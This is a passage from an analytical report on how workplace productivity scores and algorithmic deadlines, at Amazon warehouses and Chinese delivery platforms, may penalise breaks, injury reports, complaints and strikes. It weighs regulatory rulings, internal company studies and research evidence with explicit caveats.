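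The study cannot show how many Amazon workers skip or hide breaks. Its participants all came from online forums where people share such tricks, and many people Cheon approached refused to talk, often because they had signed a confidentiality agreement with Amazon or suspected that she worked for the company. But its account fits other reports of fear. The Senate committee cites nine workers who linked their fear of using the toilet to the threat of discipline, and workers told Vice that they skipped both water and toilet breaks. These sources document fear of a penalty, but they do not establish that each of these workers would have received one.

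### The French fine

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, questioned whether Amazon should have recorded such gaps at all. In December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the company's large French warehouses, €32 million. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that Amazon's need to handle orders quickly could justify using scanners, but the authority objected to how much data Amazon recorded and how long the company kept it.

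The authority held three indicators unlawful. Two recorded inactivity, and the third flagged items that a worker had stowed suspiciously fast. The authority reasoned that workers might have to justify any pause, however short, and that Amazon already had enough other real-time data to manage quality and safety. It also objected to the company keeping every worker's detailed figures for 31 days, because it considered weekly totals enough to plan work, assess performance and identify training needs.

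Silicon UK's *Amazon Challenges £28m French Fine Over Worker Monitoring* quotes Amazon as calling these conclusions "factually incorrect". The company appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, and won on all three indicators. The court reduced the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*.

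| Indicator | What it recorded, according to the CNIL | Why the court allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | An item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | It helps to find handling errors and does not set a pace |
| Idle time | Gaps of ten minutes or more | It ignores shorter pauses and does not govern legally required breaks |
| Latency | Gaps of between one and ten minutes | It covers only the time just before and after scheduled breaks |

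The court upheld the finding against Amazon for keeping each indicator for 31 days, because Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep them that long. It called this serious negligence. Amazon had not contested some smaller violations, including failing to properly inform temporary workers about how their data was used.

If the latency indicator recorded every gap of one to ten minutes, it captured most trips to the toilet. But PPC Land reports that it applied only around scheduled breaks, in which case a five-minute visit mid-morning would not have appeared in either inactivity indicator. Under both descriptions, a visit of more than ten minutes, including the walk, would have counted as idle time.

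The case concerned privacy, and neither the authority nor the court decided whether Amazon had penalised anyone for a break. The CNIL found that workers were under continuous pressure, which is evidence of how the system could affect them, but its central point was that workers *potentially* had to explain each pause. After the appeal, an employer in France can record gaps of more than ten minutes in a system like Amazon's, but it needs a good reason to keep detailed records for a month.

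### Injury reports

An injured worker may lose time at the clinic, but a larger risk is that the injury can later make it harder to meet the expected work rate. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee that Amazon disciplined people who were slower because of an injury or disability. One worker near St Louis returned to full duties during the busiest season, took painkillers every few hours, and heard from managers several times about missing the rate. Another asked for a lower rate after aggravating an old injury, but Amazon refused and offered a leave of absence instead.

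Amazon also offers injured workers light duties, such as checking receipts or cleaning the cafeteria. Its policy limits these jobs to five percent of a warehouse's workforce, however many people are injured, and allows each worker to do them for up to 180 days. If no suitable job is available, the worker goes on unpaid medical leave. The committee found that Amazon had dismissed injured workers during approved leave, often because its time-tracking systems failed. Workers who expect to lose wages or their job after reporting an injury have a reason to stay silent, although the committee did not estimate how many do.

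Employers can discourage reports more directly by rewarding a low injury rate. In the United States, the standard rate is

recorded injuries × 200,000 / hours worked,

where 200,000 is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. A crew of 20 works about 40,000 hours, so a single recorded injury takes its rate from 0 to 5, which was about the average for American warehouses in 2018. Suppose the employer promises each member of the crew $100 for a year without a recorded injury. If one of them reports a serious sprain, that person loses $100 and the other 19 lose $1,900 between them. The crew then has a reason to discourage the report, even if no manager does.

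American rules allow bonuses for low injury rates, within limits. Under regulations that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 2016, an employer's reporting procedure must not deter a reasonable employee from reporting an injury, and the employer may not retaliate against someone who does. In a 2018 memorandum, OSHA accepted these bonuses as long as employers take adequate precautions to keep workers willing to report. It suggested rewarding people who identify hazards, training staff in their right to report, and checking whether they feel free to do so. A general statement that reports are welcome may not be enough when workers could lose a large bonus by reporting an injury.

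In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which carries out audits for Congress, reported on a survey of occupational health practitioners. More than a third said employers or workers had pressed them to give less treatment than an injury needed, so that nobody would have to record it. In 2012 the same office found little research on whether bonuses reduce injury reporting, though several experts thought that rewards for low injury rates could do so.

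Treatment at Amazon's first-aid clinics, called AMCARE, can determine whether an injury must be recorded. Employers must record a work injury if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. The rules define first aid as 14 simple measures, such as ice or non-prescription painkillers at normal strength. A torn tendon can therefore be left out of the official figures if the worker keeps returning to the clinic for ice instead of seeing a doctor.

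A worker gave the committee a 2022 Amazon presentation that advised clinic staff on how to "prevent" referrals to an outside doctor on the day of the injury. Another slide recommended putting an injured worker on light duties for that day only, which by itself does not make an injury recordable. Amazon's written protocol promises workers access to outside care at any time, but some staff treated workers in the clinic for 21 days before referring them. One worker with a twisted leg received ice every 90 minutes for two weeks, and a scan after the 21 days showed a torn meniscus and two tears in a tendon.

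OSHA's inspections support the concern about missing records. The committee counted at least 20 facilities where Amazon has broken federal or state record-keeping rules since 2022. At one warehouse in New York, Amazon failed over about six weeks to record 11 injuries that had needed more than first aid. At another in Texas, it listed only 7% of 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022 as recordable. Amazon has described its errors as clerical, and says there is "no truth" to the idea that it discourages workers from reporting injuries or seeking outside treatment.

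The Texas percentage is weak evidence by itself, because Amazon logs every injury and many may have been small cuts. The New York omissions are stronger evidence, because inspectors identified the individual cases. Neither proves that Amazon meant to hide injuries. The Senate HELP Committee infers a motive from the slides and from staff who described pressure to keep the numbers down, and it often says only that the policies "may" have had this effect. Despite whatever pressure there was, Amazon's warehouses still recorded 31% more injuries than the industry average in 2023.

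Most of this evidence concerns injuries that workers had already reported to a manager or the clinic. The committee's evidence on whether workers report injuries at all comes from accounts of how managers respond. One manager told a worker with severe calf pain to stop faking it. Another worker broke a finger at the end of a Friday shift and asked for treatment only after the weekend. The head of safety then reviewed camera footage and repeatedly asked whether the injury had happened at home. The committee concludes that such questioning discourages reports. This is plausible, but the committee has no count of the injuries that workers did not report.

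Productivity scores can make work less safe even when nobody is hurt. Workers told the committee that they skipped ladders or lifted heavy items alone to keep up with the rate. The time spent on a two-person lift counts against both workers' scores, so each has a reason to avoid asking for help or giving it.

### Complaints

Complaints rarely take up as much working time as an injury or a day's strike, so the lost time may matter less than what happens when a manager starts looking at the worker's record. The JFK8 documents became public because of such a dispute, in which a worker who had collected signatures for a petition accused Amazon of unlawful retaliation. In February 2020 Amazon's lawyers sent the National Labor Relations Board the guidelines and sample records to try to get the charge dismissed.

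The filing also described a worker who accumulated 3 hours and 57 minutes of time off task in one day in 2019. The worker could justify 1 hour and 12 minutes, and Amazon dismissed them for the remaining 2 hours and 45 minutes. Vice does not report whether this was the worker who collected signatures or how the Board dealt with the charge.

A record like this could help an employer under the *Wright Line* test. So could the list of 18 dismissals at JFK8 in early 2020, since Amazon evidently dismissed others who passed two hours. A worker claiming retaliation would need to find colleagues with similar totals whom managers had excused. Such comparisons are essential because managers decided which gaps were justified, but only Amazon has the complete records.

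Several workers also told the committee that Amazon had punished them for complaining to enforcement agencies or asking for accommodations. In October 2024, Amazon dismissed Heather Goodall, the only worker named in the committee's interim report that July, citing her conduct in May. The committee expressed "serious concerns" about the timing but did not conclude that Amazon had retaliated. The committee also did not connect her dismissal to a productivity score. If Amazon did punish her for speaking out, a fairer score would not have protected her.

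In the JFK8 example, Amazon counted ten minutes of conversation between two workers as time off task, but we don't know what they discussed. Even if they were discussing a petition, counting the time would not necessarily be unlawful, because American employers may generally restrict talk during working time if they treat all subjects alike.

Platform workers face a different risk, because customers often supply part of the score. Foodinho's "excellence" score included customer ratings. Suppose a platform averages a courier's last 50 ratings and suspends anyone whose average falls below 4.6 out of 5. A courier with an average of 4.62 reports a customer for harassment, and the customer responds with a one-star rating. If this replaces a five-star rating, the average drops by 0.08 to 4.54, and the platform suspends the courier. The average contains no information about the harassment, and the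 platform may not have linked the report to the rating.

This example is an inference from how ratings work. A researcher or court could document such a penalty only by matching complaints with later ratings and suspensions for the same workers, and platforms hold those records. The example applies only to complaints that a customer knows about. A courier who complains to the platform about low pay would keep the same rating, so a suspension after that complaint would have another cause, such as a different rule or a decision by someone at the company.

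## Whether employers know of the effect and accept it

An employer's reasons for keeping the same scoring formula can change over the years. The people with power over the score may be in any of four states.

| State | What they know | Why they leave the score unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | They have no good evidence that it does harm | They see nothing to correct |
| Knowledge | They have credible evidence of harm | They have not yet decided what to do |
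| Toleration | They have credible evidence of harm | They put something else first, such as output |
| Deliberate use | They know of the harm or expect it | The harm is part of what they want |

An employer that tolerates a score's harm and one that uses it deliberately can issue identical warnings. We can tell them apart by asking what the employer would do if the harm disappeared. An employer that tolerates lost rest for the sake of output would be content with rested workers and the same output, while one that uses a score to deter strikes would lose a reason to keep the score. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in constitutional law in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned a hiring preference for veterans that mostly excluded women. The Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly "because of" an effect, not merely "in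 spite of" it.

In a large company, a safety researcher may know things that the people who set the targets have never heard. Evidence that "the company knew" must therefore show that the information reached someone who could change the score.

### What Amazon learned when it stopped scoring speed

The fullest record of a company studying its own productivity scores concerns injuries at Amazon. Injuries aren't protected conduct, but the researchers linked them to discipline, rest and time off, which are central to the question.

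In the first months of the pandemic in 2020, the total injury rate in Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below its 2019 level. The company set up an internal study, Project Soteria, to find out why. The Senate HELP Committee reports that Amazon had never before comprehensively analysed the causes of its injuries. The team, which included safety staff, statisticians and machine-learning specialists, analysed 42 variables for about 423,000 workers.

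Amazon stopped monitoring rates in early March 2020, and on 18 March it paused warnings for low speed and errors. Workers' idle time then rose. The team hypothesised that workers no longer kept up long stretches at high speed. The rise is unusually direct evidence that scoring discourages breaks, but distancing rules may also have lengthened the gaps between scans, and the idle-time figure does not separate rest from waiting.

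The Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C* reproduces papers that Amazon supplied, including the team's figures from October 2020. In warehouses with robotic shelving, workers with no warnings had a 0.51% chance of an injury. The chance was 1.02% after a first speed warning and 1.2% after a second or final one. The team attributed this to stress and fear of dismissal, partly because warnings for errors, which should encourage slower work, were associated with a similar increase in injury risk. Another possibility is that workers who are already hurt slow down and make mistakes, and so receive more warnings.

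The team also added up the unpaid time, paid time off and vacation that each worker had left. For a typical full-time worker, each extra 15 hours was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of reporting an injury. The team labelled the underlying regression "not a causal model". The low balance could be a result of the injury, since someone with a sore back may use up their hours before reporting it.

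A separate model, which the team did present as causal, gave a larger estimate. If Amazon had paused the warnings and allowed unlimited unpaid time off one week before its first pandemic measures, the chance of injury that week would have been 42% lower.

### What the pandemic confounds

A clean test would have paused speed discipline at some warehouses, chosen at random, and kept it at others. Amazon instead changed many things across its whole network within eight weeks:

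- **6 March:** unlimited unpaid time off began, and lasted until the end of April.
- **15 March:** hourly pay rose by $2.
- **18 March:** the pause in warnings for speed and errors began.
- **1 April:** distancing rules took effect, with staggered shifts and no group meetings.
- **14 April:** the first-aid clinics closed, and their staff began treating workers at their workstations.
- **1 May:** managers began offering more voluntary time off.

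Amazon also announced 175,000 hires that spring. The share of workers aged 18 to 24 rose from 23% early in the year to about 32% between April and July, and the team found that younger workers reported fewer injuries. Stock levels were lower, so the storage bins were less full and easier to reach into.

The team measured reported injuries, so a change in reporting could look like a change in safety. They thought the clinic closures had reduced reports, because workers could no longer get a short rest by visiting a clinic with a minor ache. The closures cannot explain the start of the fall, because reported injuries dropped in mid-March, a month before the clinics closed.

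May is more informative because unlimited unpaid time had just ended while the pause in speed warnings continued. Injuries rose somewhat, so time off had probably helped reduce them independently of the pause. But warnings for attendance and behaviour also rose, and per worker they exceeded their 2019 levels. Managers may have begun disciplining people on other grounds, or the return of ordinary attendance rules may have led to more violations.

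Injury rates from later years do not settle the matter. According to the company's 2022 safety report, Amazon's American operations had 8.7 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours in 2019, 6.5 in 2020, 7.6 in 2021 and 6.7 in 2022. The rise in 2021 followed the return of speed discipline, which is consistent with Project Soteria's findings. But it also followed a hiring boom that left 51% of employees with less than six months in their role, up from 39%, and new workers are hurt more often. The rate then fell in 2022 even though speed discipline was back in force.

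Project Soteria's statisticians tried to separate these influences by adjusting for workers' characteristics and comparing injuries just before and after each change. They acknowledged that many of their variables were correlated, which made the estimates unstable, and they proposed a randomised trial. Their evidence makes it plausible that the pause prevented injuries, but doesn't establish how many.

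### How Amazon's leadership responded

The team first proposed keeping the pause in disciplining workers over their speed while it continued its research, and testing more flexible time off at a few sites. Leadership approved neither. According to the team's August 2020 report, leaders wanted "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without harming productivity or on-time delivery. In its October paper, the team wrote more mildly that leaders wanted to know which variables managers could adjust.

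The team then turned the question into an optimisation problem:

maximise rate × hours × headcount, subject to injury likelihood ≤ a chosen threshold.

Injuries were no longer what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an omitted attribute. The formula would keep them from rising above a threshold, but somebody had to choose that threshold. With the likelihood of injury held at its current 0.5%, the team calculated that pickers could go from 283 to 341 items an hour. To reach that rate, Amazon would have had to raise the average balance of unpaid time from 7 hours to 53, fill every position, and increase the share of workers receiving warnings from 0.52% to 4.26%. The increase in warnings is hard to reconcile with the team's finding that warnings were associated with more injuries. The committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted this plan.

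Amazon temporarily adopted one proposal. In August 2020 the team recommended disciplining the slowest three percent of workers instead of the slowest five percent, which would expose 40% fewer people to automatic warnings. Amazon used the three percent threshold when it brought back speed discipline that October, but later returned to five percent. Its lawyers confirmed the return to the Senate HELP Committee in September 2024, but Amazon did not explain the reason for it.

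Another proposal resembles a rule that Amazon adopted later. The team wanted full-time employees to earn 3.1 hours of unpaid time a week instead of receiving 40 hours at the start of each quarter. Since April 2024, workers have earned unpaid time at almost the same rate, about 3.3 hours in a 40-hour week. No published document links the two, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But it is a reason to be cautious about the committee's broader claim that Amazon ignored most of the project's recommendations.

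By August 2020, people with power over the discipline system had received evidence that it might contribute to injuries, so Amazon was no longer unaware of the risk. It seems to have tolerated that risk when it refused to extend the pause, because the recorded objection was about productivity, not the quality of the research. There is no sign that Amazon used the effect deliberately, since it had nothing to gain from injuries and asked the team to keep looking for ways to reduce them.

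### A limit on repetitions

Around 2021 a second internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a person in a robotic warehouse could pick at most 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift before the strain on the lower back became too great. Workers have an hour of breaks, so this is about 216 items per working hour. The average was 2,398 items a shift, or 266 an hour, and workers at some sites picked more than 3,000 a shift.

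The researchers estimated that enforcing the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, such as strains and back injuries, by 19.1%. The cut from 2,398 items to 1,940 is also 19.1%, so they seem to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to repetitions. They estimated separately that each additional 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies that the same cut would lower the risk by only 3% or 4%. The second estimate may cover a wider range of injuries, but the gap is large enough to leave the benefit of the limit in doubt.

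Amazon already had software that offered workers an optional thirty-second pause every hour. The researchers proposed using it to stop assigning items to anyone on course to exceed the limit, so workers would not have had to choose between a break and the next task. They planned a smaller trial before a full pilot to measure disruption to operations. It would have included too few workers to detect any effect on injuries.

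Amazon never enforced the limit. Its lawyers told the Senate HELP Committee that the software had not worked effectively, and an Amazon witness testified that it could not enforce an upper limit for technical reasons. The company said it had chosen other ways to reduce the strain of the job. A technical failure is a good reason to drop software, but Amazon could also have lowered the expected rate without new technology. Some pickers told the committee that their expected rate was 350 items an hour, 62% above the proposed limit.

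Here too, the employer clearly knew of at least a possible risk. It probably tolerated that risk, though this is less well documented than in Project Soteria because the committee has no record of leaders weighing the limit against productivity.

### The reply from Amazon's economists

Amazon's main answer to Project Soteria came from Core AI, an internal team of economists, engineers and scientists. In 2022 Project Soteria had proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds between the robotic shelves arriving at each workstation. Amazon's head of workplace safety asked Core AI to audit the research, and the team then analysed the data itself.

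Core AI objected that Project Soteria had used warehouse averages and counted every reported injury, so it compared individual workers and counted only recordable injuries. It found that faster workers had fewer injuries across more than ten million days of picking, after adjusting for age, experience and other factors. A person who picked 250 items an hour was hurt about half as often as one who picked 100.

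The team's explanation was "frailty", which it defined as a worker's intrinsic likelihood of injury. It suggested that less skilled workers might be both slower and more easily hurt. The Senate staff accuse Core AI of blaming workers for their injuries, but "frailty" is an ordinary statistical term for differences in risk that the data do not record, and Core AI offered it as a hypothesis. Core AI also warned against treating its finding as causal and wrote that the finding did not show that rates could safely rise.

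Core AI could not follow individuals over time, so it could not tell whether slow workers were slow because they had already been hurt. It also had no data on the rates workers were *expected* to reach, and acknowledged that people might rush and injure themselves to meet a high target. Its results concern how fast people worked, but a penalty depends on the target and the discipline attached to it.

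Core AI's best attempt to isolate cause and effect used unexpected changes in workload, which speed people up or slow them down for reasons unrelated to their own fitness. It found no significant effect on injuries, but the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a substantial benefit from slower work. The effect of slowing pickers by ten items an hour could have been anywhere from a 0.3 fall in the recordable injury rate to a rise of almost 0.6. If the effect is proportional, slowing them by 50 items an hour, roughly the cut Project Elderwand wanted, could have lowered the rate by as much as 1.6, when the company's American rate was 6.7.

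A separate internal Amazon analysis of monthly figures from 2017 to 2022 found that injury rates and productivity rose and fell together in robotic warehouses, with correlations of about 0.7. The correlation was weak or absent in three other types of warehouse.

At a hearing in Washington State in October 2023, Core AI's Austin Nichols also disputed that pausing discipline had caused the fall in injuries in 2020. Amazon's lawyers have repeatedly cited the team's work as a refutation of Project Soteria. The work is a serious challenge to the proposal to slow the robots, but Core AI's written analysis did not test the pause in discipline or the three percent threshold. It also came two years after leadership had rejected the pause for other reasons.

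The "frailty" explanation, that slower workers are more easily hurt, may make the score look worse, because a rule that warns the slowest five percent would then fall most heavily on people at risk of injury. Some of them may be disabled or recovering from earlier injuries. An employer that accepted this explanation would have to ask whether its ranking was penalising poor health.

Core AI suggested experiments with more paid breaks or more time off. Amazon instead approved a pilot in 2023 that held short safety meetings for new workers every two weeks rather than monthly, and concluded that the more frequent meetings reduced musculoskeletal injuries. An employer that sincerely doubted Project Soteria's findings could have tested them at a few warehouses. Amazon did test job rotation at one warehouse, but there is no record of a trial that relaxed discipline over work speed.

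### How much weight the Senate report can bear

Most of this account depends on the committee's majority staff, who worked for a chairman, Bernie Sanders, who had already made up his mind about Amazon. In the letter that opened the investigation in June 2023, he wrote that "unacceptable corporate greed" was the only explanation for the company's failure to protect workers. The staff's interpretations therefore deserve more caution than the company documents they quote.

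Amazon gave the Senate HELP Committee 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. Only eight concerned speed and injuries, and the committee obtained those by asking for exhibits it had found mentioned in testimony. Although it had eighteen months, Amazon chose not to supply any internal emails or messages, or any Soteria report from before August 2020. The main evidence of what leaders thought of the research is therefore short notes by the researchers whose proposals they had rejected. The missing papers might contain better or worse reasons for those decisions.

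A dispute in Washington State is another reason for caution. The state's labour department cited Amazon four times for unsafe work and accused the company of knowingly putting workers at risk, but the state body that heard Amazon's appeal overturned the citations. In October 2024 the state was planning to challenge that decision. There is strong evidence that Amazon's researchers warned of a risk, but weaker evidence that its leaders believed them.

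### Relaxed rules during a union campaign

Evidence of deliberate use comes from Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where workers voted in 2021 on whether to join the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union. *Weaponizing the Workplace* (Wiggin, 2025), published in the sociology journal *Socius*, examines how algorithmic management affects an employer's ability to respond to collective action. It draws on 42 interviews and on National Labor Relations Board documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

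Amazon sent workers anti-union messages through the devices that direct and monitor them. *The Nation* (2025) reports that the messages appeared on workstation displays and in A to Z, the company's employee app. Boguslaw (2025), who summarised the study for *The American Prospect*, explains that workers could not easily ignore the app because they needed it for shift changes, overtime offers and pay records. Amazon also used the devices to ask questions that workers believed were meant to find out whether they supported the union. At compulsory meetings about the union, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records.

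At the same time, Amazon enforced quotas less strictly, stopped automatically dismissing workers who missed them, and sent many human resources managers onto the warehouse floor after complaints that the department was unresponsive and robotic. Wiggin calls this "algorithmic slack-cutting". An Amazon spokesperson responded to the study's claims in *The Register* (Northwestern University, *Teke Wiggin in The American Prospect, The Register, and ASA Podcast*, 2025). Amazon's general position is that it has no fixed quotas, but it can relax a moving cut-off or an automatic dismissal just as easily as a fixed number.

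If Wiggin's account is right, Amazon had practical control over the penalties. An employer that can switch off automatic dismissals during a campaign cannot easily argue that the software makes them unavoidable. The change also suggests that managers knew workers resented the rules, and that the warehouse could run for a time with looser enforcement.

Relaxing the rules during the campaign doesn't show that Amazon had created them to deter organising. A company could introduce quotas purely to increase output, find that workers hate them, and relax them to win votes. The campaign also may not have been the only reason Amazon relaxed them. Amazon brought back speed discipline across its network in October 2020 with the lower three percent threshold, and the union requested an election at Bessemer the following month. The campaign also ran through the holiday peak, when Amazon says it pauses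 some warnings. Comparing Bessemer with similar warehouses that had no union campaign could separate these explanations.

In *NLRB v. Exchange Parts* (1964), the Supreme Court held that an employer may not grant new benefits before a union election to influence the vote, because workers may infer that the employer can also take benefits away. Workers could draw the same inference from a temporary break from strict quotas. Under this rule, a union would have to prove why Amazon relaxed enforcement of its quotas during the campaign, but not why it introduced them.

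Of the 5,867 eligible workers, 1,798 voted against the union and 738 voted for it. Boguslaw treats the result as proof that Amazon's system was highly effective, but many other things could have affected the vote. Labor board officials later ordered a second election over claims that Amazon had illegally influenced the first.

The anti-union messages are good evidence that Amazon deliberately used its management technology against the union. The relaxed quotas are evidence that Amazon knew how the quotas affected workers and could control that effect. Neither proves that Amazon used low scores to punish union supporters, and for most workers the scores became less threatening during the campaign.

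### After the first complaint

Amazon may at first have deducted unpaid time from strikers by oversight, but it at least tolerated the effect once Paul Blundell asked for the hours back and managers refused. The managers said that no striker would lose their job, which suggests that Amazon was not deliberately using the deductions against strikers. But they did not put this promise in writing, so workers still had reason to worry.

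Deliveroo may not have thought about strikers when it designed its ranking, but it kept priority booking for months after the unions sued. This may be partly because it sincerely disagreed with them about whether the system was discriminatory.

A complaint may be wrong, and an employer needs time to investigate it. But an employer that renews the same target each quarter after it has credible evidence of harm does so knowingly. A manager may also learn from a complaint that an attendance rule makes workers reluctant to strike. Even if nobody planned that effect, it gives the manager a new reason to keep the rule. An employer that had only tolerated the effect may then start using it deliberately, without changing the formula.

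Under American labour law, an employer's knowledge that its productivity scores penalise protected activity does not by itself prove an unlawful motive, but it makes it harder for the employer to claim ignorance and gives workers something to cite. This gives employers a reason not to investigate. Project Soteria's papers were labelled "Privileged & Confidential", yet they became exhibits in a state hearing and then evidence in a Senate inquiry. Another employer might conclude that it is safer never to commission such a study, so that its managers could truthfully say they had no evidence of harm.

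## Whether the systems learn to do this or only apply fixed rules

An employer can find and change a fixed rule that penalises strikers. A learned system may penalise them because of a pattern in past data that nobody at the company chose or noticed. People who attribute the penalties to measurement error think software can pick up such a pattern without anyone intending it. Those who see scores as a means of control reply that a fixed rule is enough to penalise strikers, and employers say that people set the rules and can correct them.

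### Most proven cases involve simple rules

Software can apply a standard that a person wrote, recalculate a cut-off from co-workers' results, or use a model fitted to data or trained to maximise a reward.

| How the software sets the standard | Documented examples | Evidence of penalties for protected conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Amazon's UPT deductions and idle-time limits, Ventra's attendance points, Foodinho's no-show penalty | Rulings on strikes and medical leave; a written warning that counted time in the toilet |
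| Cut-off recalculated from co-workers' results | Deliveroo's booking windows, Amazon's slowest five percent | The Bologna ruling on strikes; no documented five percent warning that depended on a break |
| Model fitted to data or a reward | Delivery deadlines in China, DoorDash's dispatch system | Reports of pressure to ride dangerously; no ruling on protected conduct |

None of the rulings depended on a model fitted to data, although Deliveroo never disclosed its formula. Amazon's deductions from workers' unpaid time off (UPT) were simple enough to do by hand.

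These cases support the claim that an employer can penalise strikers without a learned system. They also partly support employers' claim that people can correct the rules, since Amazon's staff were able to restore deducted hours.

The record probably understates the role of learned systems, because a judge can read an attendance policy and see how it affects strikers, while the effect of a fitted model may appear only when many workers are compared using data that the company holds. Workers' accounts do not settle the matter either. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers in India and found that they believed people were making decisions that software made.

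### Deadlines learned from earlier trips

Food delivery in China is the best-documented case in which a learned standard may have become harsher because workers met it. *STTM* (2024), a paper on forecasting delivery pressure across a city's business districts, calls predicting delivery times the most common task in the industry. Platforms mainly use machine learning for it. Ele.me, for example, fitted a neural network to logistics data to predict the time from a customer's order to its delivery.

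The prediction also affects the rider. According to *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), the system calculates a deadline for each order, and the customer sees an estimated time close to it. Riders who carry several orders get longer deadlines. If a restaurant is slow, a rider can report it up to twice and gain six minutes each time for that order, but the deadlines for the other meals in the box stay the same.

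Suppose a platform sets each deadline at the average of recent trips plus a margin of *m* minutes, and riders aim to arrive *s* minutes early to avoid a penalty. As long as riders can still speed up, each retraining changes the deadline to

new deadline = old deadline − s + m.

The deadline shrinks whenever *s* is larger than *m*. Suppose an unhurried trip takes 37 minutes, the fastest possible trip takes 27, *s* is 3 and *m* is 1. A deadline of 40 minutes falls by two minutes at each retraining and reaches 28 after six. It stops there because riders cannot go any faster. An unhurried rider initially had three minutes to spare for a toilet visit, but now even a rider at top speed has only one.

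The cut can happen without anyone ordering it. The log records that a trip took 30 minutes, but not that the rider ran two red lights and put off going to the toilet to finish in that time. Real systems use many more inputs, and late trips raise the prediction again, so the example shows only how the process can work.

Reports from China fit this account. Chuang (2020), a translation of an investigation by the magazine *Renwu*, describes repeated rounds of machine learning that kept shortening delivery times, which made the engineers proud. Caixin Global (2020) also describes self-optimising algorithms, and cites the researcher Sun Ping, who said that shrinking targets encouraged riders to speed and run red lights. In Shanghai, express and food delivery drivers were involved in 325 road accidents in the first half of 2019, with five deaths and 324 injuries. The information-systems scholar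 Wang Hai and others wrote that platforms kept reducing time limits while "exploring the limits of manpower", according to a summary of their essay by SMU, a university in Singapore.

*From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a more recent text-mining study of what riders write, found that running red lights was among the most prominent subjects. Many riders said they would stop breaking traffic rules if they had enough time. They have an interest in blaming the deadlines, but the explanation is plausible.

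Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers for *When Data Becomes Judgment*. They describe the estimated arrival time as a measure that has become a target, as in Goodhart's law. They found a second way a pause can hurt a courier. Customers watching the map may take a stopped dot as a sign of laziness, and their complaints can reduce the courier's income and future orders. Some couriers therefore choose routes that look right on the map over faster ones. These detours can distort the data in the other direction, because a model trained on them would predict longer trips.

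None of this research separates the effect of learning from other causes. Deadlines may also have shrunk because managers lowered them to compete, because routing improved, or because platforms recruited more riders. In *Producing speed on demand*, a study of riders in Beijing, Zheng and Wu (2022) criticise treating algorithms as independent entities with power over workers, and look for the sources of speed in everyday practices and power relations as well as in algorithms. To separate these causes, researchers would need each version of the platforms' models and the data used to train it.

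The evidence also concerns speed and road safety more than protected conduct. Stopping at a red light takes a rider time, as a break does, but it is a legal duty. Refusing orders is closer to protected conduct, since Foodinho's couriers had done so as a form of strike. *The association between workloads and health hazard among delivery riders in China* reports that platforms there assign orders partly by a rider's past rejection rate. A rider who refused orders in protest could therefore get fewer or worse ones later, but it is unclear whether the platforms set the weight of that rate by hand or fit it to data.

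### What Chinese platforms changed

The *Renwu* investigation led to quick concessions. In September 2020, Meituan, the largest platform, promised riders eight extra minutes to wait for lifts and slow down at crossroads, according to the South China Morning Post's *Meituan, Ele.me relax food delivery time targets after backlash*. Ele.me let customers agree to wait up to ten minutes longer.

Whether an extra eight minutes would last depends on how the platform adds them. In the example above, a one-time increase in the deadline from 28 minutes to 36 would disappear after four retrainings. If the platform permanently raised the margin *m* from 1 to 9, the deadline would settle at 46 minutes and riders could return to their unhurried pace of 37.

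A year later Meituan explained more of its method. Caixin Global (2021) describes several "protection times" that the company used in setting deadlines. One reflected a city's geography and traffic, another the usual length of each stage of a delivery, and a third mainly the distance. When couriers hurry, the distance-based time should shrink less than the stage-based one, because hurrying shortens the stages but not the distance.

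Meituan later changed the penalty for late deliveries as well as the deadline. It began these reforms in 2022, and in late 2024 it tested a system in the city of Quanzhou that replaces deductions from pay with points, like those on a driving licence. 云飞 (2026), in *美团推进算法治理优化*, a Chinese technology news report, says that the system covered the whole country in 2025. Meituan also reminds riders to rest after eight hours of working on orders and logs them off after twelve.

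*算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), from the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网, reports that Meituan and Taobao Flash Shopping, the successor to Ele.me, have ended all deductions for lateness. China's official trade union federation announced this on 26 November, along with agreements on work rules and algorithms at 18 platforms with more than 25 million workers. In some of the pilot cities, late deliveries rose by only about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%. One rider said he no longer panicked at red lights. Another, who was usually punctual, saw little difference and would have preferred five or ten more minutes per delivery.

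Ending the deduction does not stop a model from learning shorter deadlines. It gives riders less reason to hurry, but a score may still affect what they earn. Taobao Flash Shopping, for instance, pays a bonus to riders whose service score is high enough.

Another change takes account of why a rider is delayed. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) describes a "red-light clock stop" that began in parts of Suzhou in late July, in which the app records the time a rider waits at traffic lights and adds it to the deadline. Meituan, Taobao Flash Shopping and JD promised trials in Beijing in August. This is the same correction as subtracting protected time, P, from counted time, T. But if a platform still trains its model on trips by riders who ran the lights, the basic deadline could keep getting shorter even as the app adds waiting time back. None of the three platforms has explained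 how it treats those trips.

Riders also get more time in bad weather. Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) quotes a rider in Tianjin whose usual 30 minutes became about 50 in heavy rain. According to China's cyberspace regulator, platforms have started showing customers a range of arrival times instead of an exact time. In June, 每日经济新闻's *美团：将持续优化计价、时长预估、路径规范等算法* (2026) reported that Meituan was exploring software to recognise difficult deliveries and add time automatically. None of these changes deals with strikes or complaints, and most of the evidence for them comes from platforms and state media.

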